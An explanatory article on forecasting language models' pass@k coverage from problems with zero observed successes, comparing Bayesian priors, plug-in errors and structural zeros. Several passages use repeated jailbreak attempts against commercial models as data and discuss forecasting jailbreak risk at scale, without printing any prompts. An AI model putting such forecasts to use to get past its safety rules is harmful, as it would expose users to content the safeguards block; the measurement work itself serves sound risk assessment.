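# Handling zero observed successes when extrapolating language model success rates

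## Why the unsolved problems decide the forecast

A language model generates its answers by random sampling, so two attempts at the same problem can end differently. To find out what a model can do, researchers often run it many times on each problem of a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) and count a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. More attempts can solve far more problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that Codex, OpenAI's model trained on public code, solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

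Counting successes on this scale requires an automatic checker. For the Codex problems, the checker was a set of unit tests, short programs that run the model's code and compare its output with the correct output. A proof assistant can check formal proofs, and an answer key can check answers to numerical questions.

Running thousands of attempts on every problem is expensive, but a model's behaviour over thousands of attempts is often what matters. A model with hundreds of millions of users receives an enormous number of requests, including attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make it break its safety rules. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) defines the forecasting problem as predicting, from a budget of a few attempts per problem, the share of problems that the model would solve with far more.

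Forecasting is difficult for problems that the model never solved in the small test. If 100 attempts at a problem all fail, the chance of success on each attempt may still be one in a thousand, and 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. But the chance may also be zero, in which case more attempts would not help.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Let p be the success probability of a problem: the chance that one attempt at it succeeds, with the model, prompt, sampling settings and scorer held fixed. Let n be the number of attempts made on each problem in the test, and k the larger number that the forecast is about. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

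pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over its problems, where p is the model's success rate per attempt on a problem. This is the expected share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, so many papers call it coverage. The residual failure is one minus coverage, or the average of (1 − p)^k, which is the expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts.

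Coverage has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. If one problem has p = 0.2 and another has p = 0, their average success probability is 0.1, and putting 0.1 into the formula gives a pass@100 of 0.99997. True coverage is about one half, because the second problem is never solved. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a calculation from the average p overstates coverage whenever the problems differ in difficulty, and that the overstatement grows as the difficulties spread out.

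The formula also assumes that p stays the same across attempts and that no attempt influences another, which excludes any procedure in which later attempts learn from earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues give the examples of self-reflection, code repair guided by error messages, and jailbreaking with prompts that adapt to the model's refusals. Singh and Singh (2026) point out in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that p depends on the length limit, answer parser and scorer as well as the problem. It also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100, so a test at 0.2 would poorly predict the results of a large run at 0.8.

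If attempts are not independent, a zero count can mean very little. Suppose that attempts come in sessions, and that a problem has a success rate of 0.1 in half of all sessions and zero in the other half, for an average of 0.05. If 100 independent attempts each had that average rate, all of them would fail about 0.6% of the time, but a single session of 100 attempts would have no successes about half the time. Bay and Yearick allow for such dependence in their model, and they estimate from released logs that it is near zero between attempts at the same problem. Independence is therefore a fair working assumption for plain repeated sampling, though the way researchers collect data can still violate it. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) concede that "independent attempts" does not quite describe one of their two datasets, in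 which the experimenters sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first successful jailbreak.

### What the standard estimator returns for a zero

We can't observe p directly, only the number of successes, s, in n attempts. Chen and colleagues showed that substituting the observed rate s/n for p in the formula gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Because (1 − x)^k is convex, noise in s/n raises the average of the failure term and lowers the average estimate of pass@k. The error can be large. With p = 0.01 and n = k = 100, the true pass@100 is 0.63, but the estimate averages 0.47.

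Their alternative, now standard, works with subsets of the recorded attempts. Pick k of the n attempts at random, without replacement. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b items from a, the chance that the chosen subset holds no success is C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k).

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's finite-sample distribution from the same random-subset argument. The estimator's expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and k of at most 100.

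On a zero-success problem, one where none of the n attempts succeeded, s = 0 and the numerator and denominator are equal. The standard estimator therefore gives 0 for every k up to n. When k is greater than n, there is no way to choose k attempts from n (10,000 from 100, for example), so both terms are zero and their ratio is undefined.

Kazdan and colleagues note that when k equals the number of attempts n, the pass@k estimate for a problem is 1 if the problem has any success and 0 otherwise. The average over a benchmark is then the share of problems with at least one success, so the share with none is the direct estimate of residual failure at n attempts. For example, *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, has 25 tasks with eight attempts each. In one of its settings, four models each left between five and eight tasks without a full pass, so their estimated pass@8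 ranges from 0.68 to 0.80.

The all-or-nothing estimate is crude for a single problem. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems on which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In a test of 100 attempts, Codex would fail every attempt at the third problem 61% of the time, and the estimator would return 0. The other 39% of the time, it would return 1. These estimates average to the true pass@100 of 0.39, but neither is close to it. Over 10,000 attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the same problem at least once.

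### Success probabilities between 1/k and 1/n

That third problem is in the group that determines the forecast. The following example compares three values of p, with n = 100 and k = 10,000.

| Success probability p | Chance of zero successes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 10⁻³⁰ | practically 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.99995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

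A problem with p = 0.5 causes no difficulty, because the test shows that it is solvable and the forecast counts it as solved. A problem with p = 0.000001 looks unsolved in the test and will most likely stay unsolved in the larger run, so counting it as unsolved adds almost no error to the forecast. At p = 0.001, in the middle row, the test usually shows 100 failures, as it does in the row below, but the larger run almost always finds a solution.

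A problem with success probability p has an expected np successes in the test's n attempts and kp in the forecast's k attempts. When np is well below 1 and kp is well above 1, the problem usually has no successes in the test but at least one in the larger run. This happens for p between roughly 1/k and 1/n, here between 0.0001 and 0.01. These limits are approximate. At p = 0.01 the test still has no successes 37% of the time, and at p = 0.0001 the larger run has at least one success 63% of the time. Singh and Singh treat a large amount of failure in this range as a warning sign for any extrapolation, but not as a measure of the forecast's uncertainty, because the success counts on the whole benchmark can sometimes narrow the forecast considerably even when there is a lot of failure in the range.

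Raising k without raising n widens the band at its lower end. Using the same test to forecast a million attempts would mean accounting for success probabilities as low as one in a million, which would make the bottom row of the table as troublesome as the middle one.

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

The number of problems in the band and their spread within it depend on the difficulty distribution, which is the distribution of success probabilities across the benchmark's problems. This distribution's behaviour near zero also explains a pattern that once puzzled researchers.

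On any one problem with p above zero, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Coverage of whole benchmarks often improves much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues examined repeated attempts by Pythia models (a family of openly released language models) at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to jailbreak commercial models with 159 harmful requests. Failure rates on individual problems fell exponentially, consistent with the formula, but the benchmark averages mostly followed power laws, falling in proportion to k^(−α) for some constant α.

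Schaeffer and colleagues resolve the puzzle with a theorem about the left tail of the difficulty distribution. In Singh and Singh's convention, let F(x) be the share of problems with success probability at most x, and suppose that F(x) is close to A·x^α when x is small. The constant α is the left-tail exponent, and a smaller α means that more problems are nearly unsolvable. Residual failure is then close to A·Γ(α + 1)·k^(−α) for large k, where Γ is the gamma function and the factor Γ(α + 1) does not depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions. If the average follows a power law, the difficulty distribution must have a power-law left tail with the same exponent.

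After k attempts, the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The fraction still unsolved is therefore about the share of problems with p below 1/k, which is F(1/k), or A·k^(−α). The full proof replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp) for p near zero and integrates. The gamma function appears because the cut-off around 1/k is gradual.

The tail of problems with success probabilities near zero can completely outweigh the average difficulty. Compare a benchmark on which every problem has p = 0.01 with one on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second is far easier on average, with a mean success probability of one half, and its residual failure after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), a power law with α = 1. Yet after 1,000 attempts, the share of problems still unsolved is about 23 times as large on the second benchmark as on the first, because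 a few of its problems have p very close to zero. In the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B is a real example of a missing tail. It was jailbroken on every prompt within the sampling budget, and its average failure fell faster than any power law.

The theorem applies at large k and assumes a smooth distribution of p, with no group of problems at exactly p = 0. If some problems do have p = 0, residual failure levels off at their share of the benchmark, as Bay and Yearick show. A real benchmark also has a finite number of problems. If all of them are solvable, the average failure rate falls exponentially once k is far above 1/p for the problem with the smallest p. The power law can only describe part of the curve before that.

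At k = 10,000, the residual failure rate depends mainly on problems with success probabilities around 0.0001 and below. A problem with p = 0.0001 shows zero successes in 100 attempts 99% of the time. The exponent of the long-run curve therefore depends on problems for which a 100-attempt test records almost only zeros. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can show how many problems have rates too low for it to measure, but cannot distinguish those rates from one another. Any method of fitting the difficulty distribution has to assume how those rates are distributed.

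Extending the visible part of the curve is unreliable. Kazdan and colleagues consider a residual failure made of two power-law terms, a large one that fades quickly and a small one that fades slowly. For example, residual failure after k attempts might be 10/k + 0.1/k^0.2. Between 20 and 100 attempts the first term dominates, and residual failure drops from 0.55 to 0.14. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts a residual failure of 0.003 at 10,000 attempts. The true value is 0.017, about six times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the slowly fading term, which was hardly visible in the test.

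### A running example

Suppose a model is tested on 100 problems with 100 attempts each. At least one attempt succeeds on 70 problems, and none succeeds on the other 30. The estimated pass@100 is 0.70, and we want to forecast coverage with 10,000 fresh attempts per problem.

The 70 solved problems add very little uncertainty to the forecast. One of them would make the forecast too high only if the model solved it at least once in the test and then failed it 10,000 times in a row. The probability of both is (1 − p)^10,000 − (1 − p)^10,100, which is at most 0.0037 for any success rate p. The expected number of such problems among 100 is therefore below 0.4, whatever the difficulty distribution. The forecast can safely count a problem as solved even if the model solved it only once in the test.

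For the 30 zero-success problems, let c be the assumed chance that one of them falls within 10,000 attempts, averaged over the 30. The forecast becomes

coverage at 10,000 attempts ≈ 0.70 + 0.30c.

The shortcut of putting an observed rate of 0/100 into the pass@k formula sets c = 0 and gives a forecast of 0.70. If all 30 problems have p = 0.000001, c is 0.01 and the forecast hardly changes. If they all have p = 0.001, c is practically 1 and the model solves the whole benchmark.

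A forecaster who assumes a power law also chooses c, because the exponent determines it. If residual failure follows k^(−α) from 100 attempts onwards, a hundredfold increase in attempts multiplies it by 100^(−α), so c = 1 − 100^(−α). The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models on mathematics problems range from 0.19 to 0.37. Rounding the ends of that range to 0.2 and 0.4 gives c = 0.60 and c = 0.84, and forecasts of 0.88 and 0.95. Of the 30 problems with zero observed successes, about 12 remain unsolved under the first forecast and about five under the second.

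## Choosing a prior near zero

In the running example, the forecast for 10,000 attempts depends almost entirely on c, the chance that a problem with 100 failures in 100 attempts yields at least one success in the larger run. To calculate c with Bayesian statistics, the forecaster must first choose a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed result at each value of p. Rescaling the product so that it totals 1 gives the posterior, the distribution for p after the test.

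When a test has produced many successes and many failures, most priors lead to almost the same posterior, but this stops being true for success rates near zero or one. *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood* (2017) compares 40 successes in 75 trials, where the choice of prior hardly matters, with 75 successes in 75 trials, where it needs care if the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is important. Zero successes require the same care if the difference between values such as 0.001 and 0.00001 is important.

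### From a beta prior to a forecast

The usual prior for a success probability p is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) for p between 0 and 1, where a and b are positive. Its mean is a/(a + b), and statisticians often read a and b as the numbers of successes and failures in an imaginary earlier test.

The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the Beta(a, b) prior density by this gives a function proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b+n−1), so the posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(a, b + n).

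The chance that the next k attempts all fail is the average of (1 − p)^k over this posterior, which is

B(a, b + n + k) / B(a, b + n),

where B(a, b) is the integral of p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. When n is much larger than a and b, the ratio is close to

(n/(n + k))^a.

This is a posterior predictive forecast, because it averages over all the values of p that remain plausible after the test.

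Calculating one attempt at a time gives the same formula. After m failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is the posterior mean, a/(a + b + m). With a = b = 1 this is 1/(m + 2), the failure version of Laplace's rule of succession. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) discusses the original version, in which every trial so far has succeeded, and observes that the estimate stays below 1 after any finite number of trials. By symmetry, the estimate stays above 0 after any finite run of failures.

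The chance that the next k attempts all fail is the product of their k chances of failure, each calculated as if all the attempts before it had failed. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses this product for one of its forecasts of success on mathematics problems, after fitting a and b to 57 problems at once. After m failures, when m is large, the chance of success on the next attempt is about a/m. Adding up a/m from n to n + k gives roughly a·ln((n + k)/n), and the chance of no success is e to the minus that sum, or (n/(n + k))^a again. This chance falls as a power of k rather than exponentially because each failure lowers the predicted chance of success on the next attempt.

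Only the part of the prior near zero affects this result. A hundred failures practically rule out values of p far above 1/n but hardly change the relative weight of values far below it. Under a beta prior, the probability that p is less than some small x is proportional to x^a. About (n/k)^a of the weight below 1/n therefore lies below 1/k, where even the larger run will probably have no successes. For a single problem, a plays the same role as the left-tail exponent α does for a whole benchmark. The parameter b mainly controls the prior near p = 1, where the failures have left almost no weight.

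With a = 1, each tenfold range of success rates near zero, such as 0.0001 to 0.001, has a tenth of the prior weight of the range above it. With a = 0.5, each range has about 32% of the weight of the one above it, and with a = 0.05 it has 89%. The choice of a therefore determines how quickly the weight falls off across ranges that a test of 100 attempts can't tell apart.

### Common priors after 100 failures

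The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The predicted chance of 10,000 more failures is then exactly 101/10,101, or about 0.01, so c = 0.99. This prior gives only a 1% probability to p below 0.01 and a 0.01% probability to p below 0.0001. Under it, a problem has only a 1 in 101 chance of failing all 100 attempts. In the running example, 30 of the 100 problems did so, which suggests that results from the rest of the benchmark can help in choosing the prior.

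Harold Jeffreys derived a different default from a rule that gives equivalent priors on any scale used to measure the unknown quantity. For a success probability, the rule gives Beta(½, ½), whose density rises without limit at 0 and 1. This prior puts more weight near zero than the uniform prior does, and c drops to 0.90.

Other defaults go further in this direction. Jouni Kerman, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, proposed Beta(⅓, ⅓) as a "neutral" choice in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (2011). Kerman shows that this prior leaves p about equally likely to be above or below the observed success rate, provided there is at least one success and one failure. The property fails with zero successes because p can't be below an observed rate of zero. Kerman concedes that the data then contain no evidence that p is above zero, so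 that conclusion has to come entirely from the prior. In the running example, Kerman's prior gives c = 0.79.

Setting a = b = 0 gives the Haldane prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It is the only prior in this family whose posterior mean always equals the observed rate. Near zero, it gives the same weight to every factor of ten, and there are infinitely many of these between zero and any positive number, so its total weight is infinite. The posterior's total weight is finite once there is at least one success and one failure. After zero successes it is still infinite, so there is no proper posterior over which to average (1 − p)^k.

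One way to avoid this is to use a beta prior with a small positive a. Beta(0.05, 0.05) has a proper posterior after any result, and in the running example it gives c = 0.21. But it leads to very strong conclusions from very few failures. After a single failed attempt, the probability that p is below one in a million is about one half. As a goes to zero, (n/(n + k))^a goes to 1 for any k, so the forecast approaches certain failure, the same result as putting an observed rate of 0/100 into the pass@k formula.

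Another way is to keep the equal weights but choose a floor, ε, below which p cannot lie. The prior density is then proportional to 1/p between ε and 1, which makes the logarithm of p uniform. To get the forecast, one needs the integral of (1 − p)^m/p from ε to 1. When mε is small, this is close to ln(1/ε) − H_m, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Dividing the integral for m = n + k by the one for m = n gives the predicted chance of failure, and subtracting this from 1 gives

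c ≈ (H_(n+k) − H_n) / (ln(1/ε) − H_n).

For large m, H_m is about ln m + 0.577. On a logarithmic scale, the numerator is therefore close to the width of the range from 1/(n + k) to 1/n, and the denominator is close to the width of the range from the floor to 1/n. After 100 failures, with a floor of 10⁻⁶, that second range spans about four factors of ten. The larger run covers two of them, and c is 0.53. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the range spans about ten factors of ten, the larger run still covers two, and c is 0.21. One hundred attempts provide practically no information about where the floor should be.

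The table gives the results for the running example. The last column is the number of further attempts needed for a problem with 100 failures to have a 50% chance of at least one success.

| Prior | Chance of success in 10,000 attempts (c) | Coverage | Residual failure | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, a = 1 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 100 |
| Jeffreys, a = ½ | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 300 |
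| Kerman, a = ⅓ | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 700 |
| Beta, a = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 100,000 |
| Beta, a = 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 100 million |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 7,500 |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻¹² | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 7.5 million |

None of these priors gives any probability to p being exactly zero, so they all imply that every problem will be solved given enough attempts. A prior that puts some probability on exactly zero would allow for problems that are never solved.

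### Where the orders of magnitude arise

The choice of prior looks only moderately important when judged by coverage, because every forecast includes the 70 solved problems. Even between the extreme cases, forecast coverage ranges only from 0.70, in the limit as a goes to zero, to 0.997 at a = 1.

Over the same range of priors, residual failure goes from 0.003 to 0.30, a factor of 100. Of the 30 problems, an expected 0.3 remain unsolved under the uniform prior, three under Jeffreys, and about 24 under a = 0.05. Because n + k is about 100 times n, the predicted failure rate is 1/101 under the uniform prior and the square root of 1/101 under Jeffreys, which is ten times higher. For a forecast of a million attempts from the same test, the Jeffreys rate would be 100 times higher than the uniform rate.

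The disagreement is far larger when the question is how many attempts a success will take. Setting (n/(n + k))^a equal to one half and solving for k gives

k ≈ n(2^(1/a) − 1).

Because 1/a is in the exponent, a moderate change in a small value of a has a large effect. Halving a from 1 to 0.5 triples the number of attempts needed for an even chance, from 100 to 300. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the number by about a thousand, from 100,000 to 100 million. A log-uniform prior is less extreme because its floor, ε, limits how small p can be. With this prior, the even chance comes at roughly three quarters of the square root of n/ε, so lowering the floor by a factor of a million raises the number of attempts by a factor of a thousand.

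The coverage forecasts are all between 0.70 and 1, but that would be little reassurance to someone deciding whether to pay for a larger run. Two priors that agree on one forecast can also disagree on another. A beta prior with a = 0.05 and a log-uniform prior with a floor of 10⁻¹² both give c = 0.21 at 10,000 attempts, but the even chance comes at 100 million attempts under the beta prior and 7.5 million under the log-uniform prior.

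Extrapolating less far reduces the disagreement between the priors but does not remove it. If k equals n, so the forecast covers only a repeat of the same test, the chance of a success after n failures is about 0.50 under the uniform prior, 0.29 under Jeffreys and 0.03 with a = 0.05. These figures are the same for 100 attempts and for 10,000 because the formula depends only on the ratio of k to n. A larger test narrows the forecast for the benchmark mainly by leaving fewer problems with zero successes.

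### Why plug-in forecasts fail

A plug-in forecast replaces the posterior with one number, usually its mean, and puts that number into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Using the mean is exact at k = 1, because the posterior mean is the chance that the next attempt succeeds. At k = 10,000, the same method gives a very inaccurate forecast.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean of the success rate p after 100 failures is 0.5/101, or 0.00495. If p is set to this mean, the predicted chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is (1 − 0.00495)^10,000, or about 3 × 10⁻²². Averaging (1 − p)^10,000 over the same posterior gives 0.10. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 10²⁰, even though they use the same prior and data.

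Values of p below 0.0001 hold about 11% of the posterior probability but account for more than four fifths of the predicted failure probability of 0.10. They barely affect the mean, which depends mostly on much larger values of p. When calculated one attempt at a time, the plug-in forecast keeps the chance of success at 0.005 even after thousands of further failures. Bayes' rule would have lowered it to 0.00005 by the end of the run.

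Plugging in the posterior mean always makes the model look more successful than the posterior implies, for the same reason that calculating a benchmark's coverage from its average success probability gives too high a figure.

Other summaries of the posterior do not solve the problem, because no single value of p gives the correct failure probability at every k. The median of the Jeffreys posterior is about 0.0023, less than half the mean, but using it still gives a failure probability of only about 10⁻¹⁰ at 10,000 attempts. The most likely value, p = 0, gives a failure probability of 1. Setting p to about 0.00023 reproduces the correct 0.10 at 10,000 attempts, but at a million attempts it gives around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while averaging over the posterior gives 0.01.

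The "rule of three" can mislead in a similar way. It takes 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit for p after n failures, since (1 − 3/n)^n is about e⁻³, or 0.05. After 100 failures the limit is 0.03, and using that value for p makes at least one success in 10,000 attempts practically certain. This result is correct but uninformative as an upper limit, since no probability exceeds 1, and it is misleading as a forecast because it treats the highest value of p consistent with the data as the true one.

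The rule of three limits the expected number of events in a repeat of the experiment with the same number of trials, but the actual number also varies by chance. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticise some users of the rule for assuming that the actual number would be at most about three. They derive the limit for the actual number from the posterior predictive distribution. With a uniform prior and a large n, the chance of exactly y successes in n further attempts is about 1/2^(y+1), which gives one half for none and one quarter for one. The chance of three or fewer is then 93.75%, which is short of 95%, and the chance of four or fewer is 96.9%, which is consistent with the "Rule of Four" they suggest for future counts.

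### The dispute over informative priors

Statisticians were debating priors for zero counts, mostly with medical examples, long before anyone sampled language models. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues against relying on default priors. One of its examples is a new contrast agent, which patients receive before an X-ray or scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new agent had a serious reaction.

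The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues then calculated the 95th percentile of the posterior for every Beta(a, a) prior with a between 0 and 1. It ranged from 1.8% at a = 1 down to values arbitrarily close to zero. They concluded that an analysis cannot be objective if its result depends so much on the choice of "noninformative" prior. They also objected that these priors, because they are symmetric, give a probability of one half to a reaction rate above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent.

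They instead base the prior on existing knowledge. They took the old agent's risk of 0.15% as the prior mean and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgments. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022%, about one eightieth of the upper limit from the rule of three.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen disagreed in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), which is about the case of zero events. By Kerman's account, they criticised priors with a parameter below 1, especially one close to zero, for influencing the posterior too much. Their 2009 paper supports the uniform prior among the default candidates. Of the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner reproduce the rule of three. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017), Tuyl again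 defended the uniform prior, this time for outcomes with several categories, some with zero counts.

Kerman's calculations give some support to the criticism of small a. He built a Beta(0.042, 29.38) prior in the style of Winkler and colleagues from 2 adverse events among 1,400 patients, then imagined a new trial with the same result. The posterior median was 16% below the rate observed in both trials, even though the new trial was almost 50 times the size of the prior's imaginary sample. He also objected to the uniform prior, because it pulls estimates towards one half. With a single success in many trials, it leaves up to 74% of the posterior above the observed rate.

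He also found that the recipe of Winkler and colleagues does not determine the prior. Beta(0.224, 156.4) has the same mean and 95% point as Beta(0.042, 29.38). This is a serious weakness for long extrapolation. If a forecaster's judgments about a benchmark problem matched that mean and 95% point, both priors would fit them. But after 100 failures, Beta(0.042, 29.38) gives a 17% chance of success in 10,000 attempts, and Beta(0.224, 156.4) gives 56%. The mean and the 95% point mostly describe the upper part of the distribution, so they constrain the exponent a only loosely.

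Setting the parameter a directly requires estimating the probability that p is below 1/10,000, given that it is below 1/100. For a beta prior this probability is close to (1/100)^a, so an estimate of one half corresponds to a = 0.15 and c = 0.50. But making this estimate is almost the same as making the forecast itself. If an expert has good reasons for the estimate, the formula adds very little to their judgment.

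The argument from the rule of three has a similar limitation. Comparing a prior's upper bound with 3/n tests how large p might be, which is sensible in a drug trial. A forecast from 100 attempts to 10,000 depends on how small p might be, and the uniform prior's match with the rule of three is no evidence about that. The case for informative priors is stronger in principle, because the default priors differ by a factor of ten or more in residual failure and observing zero successes doesn't show which one to use. However, it is hard to find information about success probabilities of one in ten thousand. One obvious source is the model's results on other problems.

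Choosing the prior after seeing the results is also risky. *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood* warns that a researcher who adjusts the prior to make the estimate look right is hardly learning from the data, and that an informative prior chosen late needs a justification that doesn't refer to the data. In the running example, a forecaster who finds 0.997 too high can switch to a = 0.1 and lower the coverage forecast to 0.81 without running another attempt.

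### Caution about a risk is optimism about a capability

The uniform prior is appealing partly because it seems conservative. For both drug side effects and jailbreaks, a prior that favours larger values of p errs on the side of safety. If 100 jailbreak attempts have failed on each of 30 harmful requests, the uniform prior predicts that about 99% of the requests will have at least one success within 10,000 attempts, which is a cautious assumption for anyone defending the model.

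On a mathematics benchmark, the same calculation predicts that the model will solve 99% of the problems on which it has so far always failed. That is very optimistic, and a laboratory that relied on it might waste a lot of computing power. A prior with a = 0.05 predicts fewer successes, so it gives a cautious forecast of mathematical ability but could lead users to underestimate the risk of jailbreaks. Whether a prior is conservative depends on whether success is good or bad for the person using the forecast.

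Winkler and colleagues had a personal example of how a cautious estimate can mislead. Smith, one of the three, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the programme had seen no false positives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 for this rate. With that "conservative" value, the probability that she was ill is below 2%, whereas with a rate of zero it is 100%. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts, settled on a Beta(1, 999) prior for the rate, and arrived at a probability of 5.3%.

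Overstating the false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely, which is not cautious if the child is sick. Winkler and colleagues recommend that the forecaster describe the uncertainty about p as accurately as possible, report the whole distribution, and leave caution for the decision that follows. For a forecast from zero counts, this means giving c together with the prior behind it, preferably for several values of a. A developer worried about jailbreaks and a laboratory planning a large mathematics run can then each weigh the errors that would hurt them.

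### Current uses with few attempts

Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior are used for language models, and both work well for purposes that involve few attempts. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026) recommend the uniform prior for ranking models. In the simplest case, where answers are right or wrong, they estimate each problem's success probability by its posterior mean and average these estimates over the benchmark. They tested the method on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 80 trials per problem, and compared its rankings with those from pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8.

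Their ranking of 11 models on problems from the HMMT 2025 competition reached its final order after an average of about 44 trials, compared with about 70 for the best pass@k ranking. On BrUMO 2025 problems, the averages were about 27 and 49. This is good evidence that average accuracy with a measure of uncertainty ranks models more reliably than pass@k does when samples are small.

A model ranking based on posterior means is no evidence for using the uniform prior to extrapolate, because any beta prior would give the same ranking. With s successes in N trials, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a posterior mean of (s + a)/(N + a + b). Averaged over problems, this increases linearly with average accuracy for any fixed a and b, so the order of the models stays the same. Hariri and colleagues prove this for the uniform prior, and Beta(0.05, 0.05) would have produced an identical ranking. But for a problem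 that a model failed in all 80 trials, the uniform prior gives about a 99% chance of a success in 10,000 attempts, while Beta(0.05, 0.05) gives about 21%.

Hariri and colleagues also tried building priors from the results of an older version of a model. In simulations with biased coins, this improved the ranking when the new version had few trials, but using too many old results made the ranking worse as new trials accumulated. Such a prior is of limited help for a zero-success problem. If the old version failed 16 times out of 16, the prior becomes Beta(1, 17), and 100 new failures then give c = 0.988, compared with 0.990 under the uniform prior. The earlier failures have the same effect as a slightly larger n, and they leave a at 1.

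In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the Jeffreys prior in a method for choosing training problems. They study a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each problem several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from it. To predict how often this will happen, they estimate the success probability from s successes in four attempts as (s + ½)/5, the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior.

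A problem with no successes in four attempts thus gets an estimate of 0.1 instead of 0. The predicted chance that all answers in a group of eight are wrong then falls from 1 to 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Removing this correction lowered the accuracy of the trained models. The estimate does not have to be very accurate, because it only has to stop the method from ruling out a problem after four failures.

The plug-in forecast of 0.43 comes from substituting the single estimate p = 0.1 into (1 − p)^8, and its error is tolerable for eight attempts. Averaging (1 − p)^8 over the posterior gives 0.59, so the plug-in value is too low by about a quarter. At 10,000 attempts, plugging in 0.1 would give a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸, whereas averaging over the same posterior gives 0.02. Even that average depends on the Jeffreys prior's assumption about success probabilities far too small to measure with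 four attempts.

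## Unsolved or unsolvable

The priors compared so far all rule out a success probability of exactly zero. But some of the 30 unsolved problems in the running example may be impossible for the model under the test conditions. Coverage would then stay below 100% no matter how large k is.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid model for zero-inflated proportion data*, distinguish sampling zeros, which occur by chance where success was possible, from structural zeros, which occur where success was impossible. In one of their examples, a trawl survey off the northeastern United States caught a single Atlantic cod among 88 million fish in 2,958 hauls from water warmer than 18°C, while colder water yielded millions of cod. A cold-water haul without cod is probably a sampling zero. A warm-water haul without cod looks like a structural zero, but the single cod shows that the probability there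 was very small, not zero.

On a benchmark, a zero count is a sampling zero if p is above zero and a structural zero if p is exactly zero.

### Can a success probability be exactly zero?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability. Under plain sampling, every correct solution therefore has some chance of appearing.

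This argument does not establish how large the chance is. Suppose that only one text of 500 tokens solves a problem, and that the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half. The chance of writing that text is 0.5^500, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Most problems accept many different texts, which raises the chance, but knowing that p is above zero is still no reason to expect a success within any affordable number of attempts.

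Common sampling settings can make the success probability p exactly zero. Many systems use truncated sampling, which discards the less likely tokens at each step, for example by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. If every correct solution needs a discarded token at some point, p is zero. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all attempts are the same and p is either 0 or 1. A length limit also makes p zero if even the shortest correct solution is too long.

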